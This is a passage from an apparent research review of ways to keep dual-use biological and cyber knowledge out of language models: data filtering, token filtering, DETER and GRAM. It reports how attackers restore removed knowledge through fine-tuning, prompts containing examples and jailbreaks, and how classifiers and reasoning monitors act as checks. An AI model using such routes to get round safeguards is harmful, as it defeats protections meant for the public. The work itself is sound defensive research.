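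O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, which limits the uplift. This applies to information that is easy to find and understand, but less so to a paper that a novice can find but not follow, because the model could explain it. The test doesn't measure how much a filtered model would help with that, because the answers to its questions were in the abstracts. Answering such questions is much easier than applying a paper to a failing experiment.

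For a closed model, the ability to use supplied text could even be an advantage. The provider could keep dual-use biology in a database, rather than in removable parts of the model, and connect the database only for vetted users. For everyone else, the provider could screen the files and search results the model reads.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked much less well against toxic language. Two other groups had removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data and found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

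O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of those models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, but much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of such answers. Circuit breaking protected both models.

Deep Ignorance suggests that filtering works better on dangerous biology than on insults because the biology depends on precise facts. To name the mutation that changed how a virus spread, a model needs one fact, which may appear in only a few documents. If the filter removes them all, the model can't easily work out the fact from other text. But a model that has never read an abusive forum can still write insults, because it knows the words and how people argue, and a few examples in the prompt can show it the tone.

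The willingness to answer a harmful request is also a tendency of this kind, so filtering can't replace refusal training. A filtered model might agree to help with a weapon but give useless instructions, and it might still give good help with fraud, which requires little specialist knowledge. Deep Ignorance presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the experiments on toxic text used small models, but the explanation fits both sets of results.

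### Arguing that a model can't, when it might only be refusing

One reason to filter a closed model's training data is that its other safeguards can fail. O'Brien and colleagues expect that classifiers will reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. An attack that gets through does less damage if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

A provider would also like evidence that the model lacks the ability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. In one kind, based on inability, the provider argues that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, so the provider need not show that every safeguard will hold.

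Testing with prompts alone is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, because nobody can try every prompt. Che and colleagues propose attacking the model more severely than a customer could. In their experiments, fine-tuning on a small number of examples brought out more hidden knowledge than the best prompts did. If such an attack brings out nothing, a new prompt is less likely to. The circuit-broken Llama seemed to have lost the knowledge when tested with prompts alone, and only tampering showed that it hadn't.

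Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which complicates the evidence. A model that answers biology questions after training on 24,000 biology papers may have learned the answers from them, so the result is weak evidence of what it knew before. Training on unrelated text avoids this problem. If the score rises after training on Wikipedia articles that don't contain the answers, the model must already have had the knowledge. The score rose this way with circuit breaking but not with filtering. For a closed model, this test takes little compute and is probably better evidence of inability than the 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, although those steps matter more if someone steals the weights.

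Even a convincing result would support only the claim that the model can't answer from memory. The safety case would still need to cover what happens when the model can search the web.

### Would it work in a frontier model?

The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 18 times as many as were used to train these models. Even the unfiltered model did poorly on the biology in question, scoring 43% on the questions that can't easily be guessed, while an ordinary Llama model of similar size scored 65%. This made it easier to show that filtering leaves a model without this knowledge, because the model would have had little of it anyway.

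A larger model might also work out the missing facts from related subjects that the filter leaves in. But some evidence suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026) found this when they removed medical text from training data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. With the most precise version of the filter, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing to learn the same amount of medicine.

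Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Among the models trained with viral proteins, larger ones were much better at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins. The models trained without them gained only 36% as much from increased size (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

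However, 36% is still above zero, and the largest filtered model was better at the unwanted task than the smallest filtered one. The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. A provider that wants to argue that its model is safe because it can't do the task needs the model's ability to stay below some dangerous level, and a widening gap doesn't guarantee that.

Harmless fine-tuning also undid more of the filtering's effect in the protein models. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins also improved, closing 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed ahead. The Wikipedia articles in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, perhaps because they did not involve the skill that the test measured. A provider that relies on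 filtering should therefore also test whether fine-tuning on permitted subjects close to the forbidden one restores the filtered ability. Training on the removed proteins fully restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports another reason for caution about filtering. It tested Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The researchers trained a simple probe on the model's internal activations with only 37 examples, and it predicted the virulence of influenza viruses 77% better than a probe on a general language model did. Evo 2 had apparently learned something relevant from the remaining genomes. But DNA and protein sequences follow shared biological rules, so a model may be able to fill gaps in them more easily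 than gaps in a collection of facts.

WMDP-Bio is also a weak proxy for the risk, because it mostly tests whether a model remembers facts, while OpenAI worries more about repeated, tailored troubleshooting. A frontier model that lacked many of the facts might still help a determined person interpret a failed experiment by reasoning from general biology. The experiment can't settle whether it would, because it used a model with 6.9 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. The results are good evidence that filtering keeps specific facts out of a model, but much weaker evidence about how much filtering would reduce the uplift from the best models.

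### DETER: suppressing knowledge during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts and added these versions to the final stage of training. This didn't help, and the models' scores rose on several tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers still familiarised the models with the subject, which made them better at guessing.

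A simpler approach has since done better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the training data and then use some of the removed documents to train the model in reverse. Ordinary training changes the weights in the direction that makes the next token more probable. After every 50 such steps, DETER takes one step that makes the tokens of a removed document less probable. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

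ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on permitted text)

suppression step: new weights = old weights + *c* × η × (gradient of the loss on removed text)

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, η is the step size, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Researchers had used such reversed steps for unlearning before, but the steps tend to damage the model's other abilities. In DETER, ordinary training continues between reversed steps and can repair much of that damage.

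Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune a filtered model on before it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER | DETER compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
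| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage grows quickly with model size, while unlearning after pretraining adds little at any size. That makes DETER promising for larger models, but the amounts of text are very small. Even for the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of its pretraining data, and every method failed during the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi ran. These figures aren't comparable with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, because learning to predict medical text is a different test from answering hard questions about it.

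The largest model trained with DETER also did slightly worse on biology questions than a model with filtering alone, though its general abilities were about the same. Mistakes by the classifier that chooses the documents could make this worse. If a filter wrongly removes a page about vaccines, the model doesn't learn from it, and if DETER then uses that page for suppression, it also trains the model to be worse at predicting the page's text.

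## Anthropic's training-data filters: weapons documents and single tokens

Anthropic published a filtering experiment in August 2025, the same month as Deep Ignorance. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filter worked, but its effect was small. In a later paper, an Anthropic researcher and an independent colleague filtered single tokens and got a much larger effect, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons.

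### Choosing a classifier

Anthropic's filter scores every document for harmfulness and drops those above a threshold. Chen and colleagues compared several ways to produce the score.

| Method | How it recognises a harmful document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules | Too high for the whole corpus |
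| Comparison of two models | A model familiar with weapons texts predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| Word-pair classifier | A simple program learns which words and pairs of words are typical | Very low |
| List of names | A program counts dangerous names relative to the document's length | Lowest |

The researchers had no labelled documents to test these on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The harmful ones were answers to questions about weapons, from a version of the model without refusal training. The harmless ones were answers to exam questions in chemistry and biology. The researchers graded most of the methods by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful documents that the method flags):

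F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sonnet with written rules scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small classifier instead and tested two additions to it, the list of names and a second check by Sonnet.

They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. The list of names made no consistent difference. With the second check by Sonnet, the filter stopped working, and the filtered model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than the unfiltered one. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the documents Sonnet wrote for the test. A high F1 score on invented documents is weak evidence that a filter will work, and a developer may have to train a model to find out.

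### One third, or three percentage points

Using the small classifier alone, the researchers cut a model's accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. The questions came from WMDP, the collection that includes Deep Ignorance's biology test. Anthropic describes the result as a 33% reduction. The company counts only what the model scores above the 25% expected from guessing:

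(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's margin over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's, a drop of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy. By the rough correction for guessing used earlier, the unfiltered model could answer about 12% of the questions and the filtered one about 8%.

The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the error margins are standard errors, the difference is about five times its own standard error, and the reduction is 33%, give or take about five or six points. But the unfiltered model barely did better than guessing, so the experiment can't show how much the filter would lower the score of a model that answers most of the questions correctly. The filter also left most of the unfiltered model's small advantage over guessing in place.

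The 33% could also understate the filter's effect, because O'Brien and colleagues found that models can guess many WMDP answers from their wording. If a model without weapons knowledge could score 28% that way, filtering would have removed 2.9 of the 5.7 points above that score, or about half.

The filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one at predicting prose and code, and on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, chemistry and biology. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell the most. The researchers tried several filtering thresholds and apparently used these same tests to choose the one for the headline result, so the filtered model might do slightly worse on new tests. They left for later work the question of how much lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning the model or putting the missing information in a prompt.

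### Why single tokens?

Filtering by document is crude because the filter has to keep or drop a whole news report on a war, even though only one paragraph might be about disease. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of educational web pages, their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens in those pages were medical. Most of the pages it kept also contained at least a few medical tokens. Models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some French from quotations in those pages.

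Rathi and Radford tried two ways to filter tokens. In masking, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them:

loss = sum over all tokens of *m* × −ln(probability of the token, given the text before it)

Here *m* is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This leaves gaps in the text, whereas masking keeps the sentences intact but may still let the model learn something about medical words from seeing them.

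Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computers. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one kind of text. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and the researchers kept the 600 with the most reliable descriptions. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one feature responded to it at all. The second rule lets the filter catch all of "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

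Running this tool on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used its labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier combines two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894.

Even a small share of labelling errors, introduced at random, made filtering much less effective. A provider can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but then loses more harmless text. Filtering also has to start early, because waiting until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

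### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After training with token removal, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

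Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to the size of the model, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters. In medicine, the token-filtered model was about as good as an unfiltered one with 22 million parameters, compared with about 330 million for document filtering. The smallest model in the main comparison had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extending the trend beyond the models they measured, and "thousands" is a safer reading.

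The 7,000-fold slowdown also sounds more dramatic than the change in the model's predictions, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute^−0.05, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would raise it by about 56%. But the filtered models' answers were clearly worse. They scored close to chance on two medical exams. When they answered health questions in their own words, token filtering reduced correctness 10-fold according to one part of the paper and up to 20-fold according to another. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking gave bullying and social media as causes.

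Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern with proteins.

Token filtering slightly reduced the models' scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering. But the researchers counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, so the filtered models would have been much less useful to a vaccine developer.

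### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that has never read about a subject might not recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. They also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level, and compared that with the amount needed for a model that had gone through unlearning.

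| Filter | Medical text needed to restore the ability, compared with unlearning | Result of refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times as much | Refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions |
| Tokens, masking | 3 times | Refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and answered ordinary ones |
| Tokens, removal | 13 times | Refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase for ordinary ones |

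Rathi and Radford think the model trained with removal needed only to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. That would explain why this result differs from the earlier ones on toxic language, where a filtered model knows all the words in an insult. If they are right, a provider could probably teach such a model to refuse a whole missing subject, but not to refuse one part of it and help with another. In another test, small models trained with token filtering had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

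### OpenAI's less encouraging result

OpenAI also reported on filtering when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It had filtered the pretraining data for CBRN material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After training both models not to refuse, they found that gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o4-mini on biology, and concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

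This is fair evidence that halving the biology data had little effect, but weak evidence about removing a subject thoroughly. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance that all ten disappear is 1 in 1,024, so the model can almost certainly still learn the fact. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores. Some of the tests involved troubleshooting failing experiments, where general reasoning can make up for missing facts.

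Kyle O'Brien, lead author of Deep Ignorance, said OpenAI's result was hard to reconcile with his own and Anthropic's, and called for more public research. The three results conflict less than they seem to, because the filters differed greatly. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, while OpenAI mainly tested the effect of keeping half.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that OpenAI's filtering had done very little, though he gave a 40% chance that it had a big effect. He expected a good filter to lower the model's score on a virology test considerably, and saw no sign of that.

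Wallace and colleagues also suggest that, since cutting the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by training the model on more of it. But they acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might make the model more capable, and they did not test this.

### What companies say about released models

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how well it works. According to *gpt oss*, OpenAI's documentation for that model, the company reused the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o, so at least one of its closed models had gone through similar filtering. OpenAI's *gpt 5* describes classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of GPT-5's training data, and gives sexual material involving minors as its example. That description doesn't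 show how much weapons knowledge, if any, the company removed.

Moonshot published a more useful comparison in October 2026 for its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but still did better than the previous Kimi model.

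This probably did not test filtering from the start of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes in post-training. If so, the model may have kept what its base had already learned about hacking. That would help explain the modest effect, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering works much less well when it starts late.

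### Could a capable model work out what is missing?

A filtered model might still learn the forbidden subject if the filter misses a few documents, since a larger model may need only those few. It might also work the subject out by combining facts from permitted text, as someone who understands enough chemistry can work out some things they never read. Casper and colleagues list both as open problems and cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of their training data.

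The trend towards more effective filtering in larger models is some evidence against the first worry, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence against the second, because Rathi and Radford mostly measured how well a model predicts the next medical token. A model could do badly at that and still reach a correct answer after pages of reasoning, but their models were too small to reason at length. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn the subject from the few examples the filter misses or from a web search.

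Even then, they argue, filtering would help. A model that has to work out a dangerous answer step by step writes far more than one that has memorized it, which gives a classifier more chances to detect it. This is a good argument for closed models because the provider can read the reasoning. Some knowledge is also hard to deduce because people learned it from experiments. A model might work out why a procedure should succeed but not which of several conditions works in practice.

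A model with internet access may be able to look up filtered information instead of deducing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore concludes that training alone can give only a limited guarantee, although it reports that Deep Ignorance's models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile retraining.

Search was one reason Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained in 2026 that removing only text directly about weapons had little effect on what its models could do. Removing enough to make a difference would probably have taken out so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new attack.

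O'Brien replied that outsiders need more evidence to judge this, because Anthropic had not explained how thorough its filters were or whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology. In his experiments, replacing them had prevented most of the damage to general biology knowledge. His objection is reasonable, but Fable 5 needed strict biology safeguards, so any filtering Anthropic had done was evidently not enough by itself, which gives Wei's account some support.

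Rathi and Radford suggest that a closed model's provider could offer the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. The provider could make the fully capable version by training the filtered model further on the text that was removed, which Rathi and Radford expect to be much cheaper than training from scratch. The provider would then have to test and maintain two models, or more if it wanted to give virologists and security researchers access to different subjects.

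## GRAM: dual-use knowledge stored in removable parts of a model

Filtering the training data produces a model with a fixed set of abilities, so a provider that wants to offer advanced virology knowledge only to vetted laboratories needs a second model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train one model on all the data while confining the dangerous knowledge to weights that the provider can delete or switch off.

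### Controlling where a model learns

Ordinary training adjusts nearly all of a model's weights slightly, based on how each contributed to the model's error on a piece of text. This spreads knowledge of any one subject through the network, which is partly why unlearning it later works so badly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked some of these adjustments, depending on the text, so that the model could learn certain things only in certain parts of the network.

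The researchers also noticed that related knowledge tended to end up in the same part of the model, an effect they called absorption. In one test, they allowed a model to learn the word "California" only through a single number in the activations of its middle layers. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted those words.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of every layer for the knowledge they wanted to remove. When the model trained on text labelled as dangerous, all its weights helped predict the next token, but only the reserved ones changed. On some of the text known to be harmless, they switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The model trained normally on everything else, including any dangerous text that the labelling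 missed. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

### Why missed documents do less damage

If a filter misses a virology paper, the model learns from it as from any other text. With reserved weights, which the developer later deletes, the rest of the model may learn much less from the paper. The reserved weights have already learned a lot of virology from labelled papers when the model trains on an unlabelled one. They help predict its text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. They also respond more strongly to virology than to other text, so most of the new learning happens in them.

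Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage by this definition is always 100% for a filter. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

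Spanish is much easier to tell from English than virology is from medicine, so the researchers also tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They used the labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which gives each article one main subject and so misses biology in articles about other things. The table shows each model's losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could have predicted text on the subject equally well with 5% of the compute.

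| Subject | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out | Reserved weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | About 95% | About 95% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Deleting the reserved weights removed slightly more biology knowledge than the broad filter did and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It also slightly reduced general ability, whereas the filtered models improved on other subjects because filtering left more training time for them.

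The removal also withstood retraining on biology. The model with deleted weights needed 350 training steps to predict biology as well as the ordinary model, the same number as the broadly filtered model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 50. However, the model with deleted weights regained the knowledge faster at first than a filtered model of equal general ability, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

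However, the full version would have served a laboratory poorly. With the settings used for the table, it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before the deletion. The reserved part was tiny, and the rest of the model had not been allowed to learn from labelled biology at all. Looser settings and a larger reserved part reduced that penalty to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%. A provider that wants to serve both versions therefore has to trade better biology in the full version against less complete removal in the other.

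### GRAM, step by step

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The researchers, mostly from AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, developed GRAM with Anthropic.

Before training, they add small groups of neurons to every layer, one group for each dual-use subject. A layer's neurons then produce the following output:

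output = general neurons + *m*₁ × (group 1) + *m*₂ × (group 2) + …

Each *m* is 1 if its group is on and 0 if it is off. The general weights learn from general text as usual. In some of these training steps, the program also switches on a random group, because otherwise turning a group on later makes the model worse at general text.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the general neurons and the virology group make the prediction together. Training always updates the virology group but freezes the general weights part of the time. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights simply as frozen, but in the main experiments, training still updated them on 30% or 50% of the batches of dual-use text. Freezing them on every such batch separates the knowledge more cleanly but produces a weaker model.

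After training, the provider can delete a group or leave it in place. Each group is either on or off, so the number of possible versions doubles with every subject:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁴ = 16 versions from four subjects

Four subjects give 16 possible versions of the model, and ten would give 1,024. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. The researchers reported results only for the versions with no groups, one group or all four groups on. Virology performance was the same with all four groups on as with the virology group alone, even though the model had never trained with more than one group active. This is encouraging for the untested combinations.

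Giving each subject its own group becomes impractical for very fine control, because every group adds parameters. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead gives each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own random selection of 100 neurons per layer from a shared pool of 8,000. Switching off an article's selection removes facts found only in that article and keeps facts that other articles repeat. This would suit a publisher who wants one article removed, but dangerous facts may appear in many papers, so to remove them a provider would have to treat the whole subject as a single source.

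### Stories, science papers and seven sizes

Roland and colleagues scored their models by comparing them with an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / its full training

A ratio of 1 means the two models predict a subject equally well. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts it only as well as the ordinary one did halfway through its training.

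The researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million short children's stories about 48 topics, and made four of the topics removable. For comparison, they trained five models on filtered data. They also tried LoRA, which added a small trainable part for each topic to a model trained only on the general stories, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method. They then retrained every model on 128 stories from each removed topic to see how much of the removed knowledge came back.

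| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, with about a fifth as much training. By contrast, retraining undid nearly all of the unlearning. The effect also appears in the stories. Given an opening about a strange whirring noise outside a house, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when its alien group was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when the group was deleted.

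In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering on general text and the removed subjects. It also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while retraining restored most of what the unlearned model had lost.

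Roland and colleagues then repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, those with a subject removed fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject, and retraining recovered less. However, they point out that the larger models still predicted the removed subjects better than the smaller ones did.

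The trend in retraining is also less impressive than it sounds, because the attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens per subject, however large the model. That was about 22% of the smallest model's training data on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered biology models with about 600 times as much text. The GRAM paper predicts that a better-equipped attacker would recover part of the knowledge, as happens with filtering.

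### How much knowledge went missing?

Matching a filtered model helps only as much as the filtering does. In a comparison at 200 million parameters, GRAM without the relevant groups still had a compute ratio of 0.69 on the removed subjects, meaning it predicted those texts about as well as the ordinary model did 69% of the way through training. If loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.05, as in the earlier example, GRAM's loss on those texts was less than 2% higher than that of the fully trained ordinary model.

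Roland and colleagues suggest that small models get better at specialised text mainly by getting better at language in general, which deleting a group doesn't affect. The general web pages may also have contained some material on the removed subjects. Larger models learn more subject-specific knowledge, so the gap should keep growing. However, these experiments are much stronger evidence that GRAM imitates filtering than that either method would stop a frontier model from helping with a weapon.

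Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predict the next token. Nobody has shown that a GRAM model without its virology group fails at a laboratory task, or that one with the group is good enough for a laboratory to want. The models had no training as assistants, and they don't know whether such training would weaken the separation between dual-use knowledge and the rest of the model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used gradient routing in later training stages, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but their aim was to remove cheating on tasks rather than dual-use knowledge.

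### Is GRAM better than a simple add-on?

LoRA is a serious alternative to GRAM because adding small parts to a finished model is simpler. It worked about as well as GRAM for the same amount of training, both in the 800-million-parameter test and at all seven sizes. The researchers warn that these results favoured LoRA because the add-ons were trained on little specialised text, and that LoRA may struggle when an add-on has to learn more.

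GRAM did better in two other situations. One is when a user needs several kinds of knowledge at once. For example, a laboratory that studies the security of biological research might need both virology and cybersecurity. GRAM's groups worked well together, but when the researchers switched on all four LoRA add-ons at once, the model got worse at everything.

GRAM also removed dual-use knowledge better than filtering or LoRA when labels were missing. The researchers hid half the labels in the training data of models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the main part of the model learned the dual-use subjects, and its compute ratio on them was 0.85. GRAM trained on the unlabelled text with every group switched on, and the ratio after deletion was only 0.60, but it performed slightly worse on general text (0.96 compared with 0.99).

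That matters for a provider that has to label trillions of tokens with a cheap classifier. But Roland and colleagues chose the missing labels at random, while a real classifier makes its mistakes on particular kinds of text. If it consistently missed dangerous material in an unusual format, for example, the removable parameter group would have few labelled examples of that kind to learn from. The researchers list the effect of such systematic errors as an open question.

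### Knowledge that doesn't separate

GRAM faces the same problem as filtering, because much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. The GRAM paper acknowledges that no method may be able to cleanly separate dangerous abilities from useful ones when they overlap heavily.

With GRAM, a broad boundary would block fewer legitimate users, because a provider could put most of virology in a group and switch it on for vaccine developers. Doctors and students without special access would still lose that knowledge. The provider would also have to decide where to put shared knowledge. If it put basic cell biology in the virology group, the public model would become much worse at ordinary medical questions. If it left too much in the general weights, deleting the group would achieve little.

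As with filtering, a capable model might work out the missing knowledge, or a user might supply it in the prompt. When a reader raised this in a forum discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, someone replied that the provider of a closed model can monitor what users supply, and that processing so much material takes extra computing. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes GRAM depend on screening when the removed knowledge is easy to find.

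### One full model, many kinds of access

GRAM suits closed models because the provider keeps the weights. The provider can hold the full version, switch groups on for each customer, and withdraw them later. The publisher of an open model would have to delete the dangerous groups before release. Vetted laboratories would then lose access to those groups too, unless the publisher gave them a separate copy that it could not take back.

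GRAM can also let providers grant access more selectively than they do now. If the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had GRAM's groups, a vetted security company could use a version with cybersecurity knowledge but without advanced virology. Someone who stole the company's API key would be limited to that same version, and jailbreaking the public version would expose neither subject.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Its researchers have not tested the method at frontier scale or in the company's normal training process, and Roland and colleagues expect that building it into such a process would take significant effort.

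A provider that adopted GRAM would have to guard the full version, because anyone who stole those weights would get every group and could switch them on. A software error that set one *m* to 1 for the wrong customer would expose a whole subject without a jailbreak. The provider could reduce both risks by deleting the groups from the copies that serve the public and keeping full copies on fewer, better-protected machines, though it would lose some of the savings from running a single model. It would also have to limit public fine-tuning to the reduced version.

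The groups protect against misuse only while they are switched off. If a provider switches on the virology group for a vetted laboratory, a jailbreak can extract virology knowledge from the model just as it could from a conventionally trained one. The provider would still need refusal training, classifiers and logs for such accounts, with rules loose enough to let the laboratory do its work.
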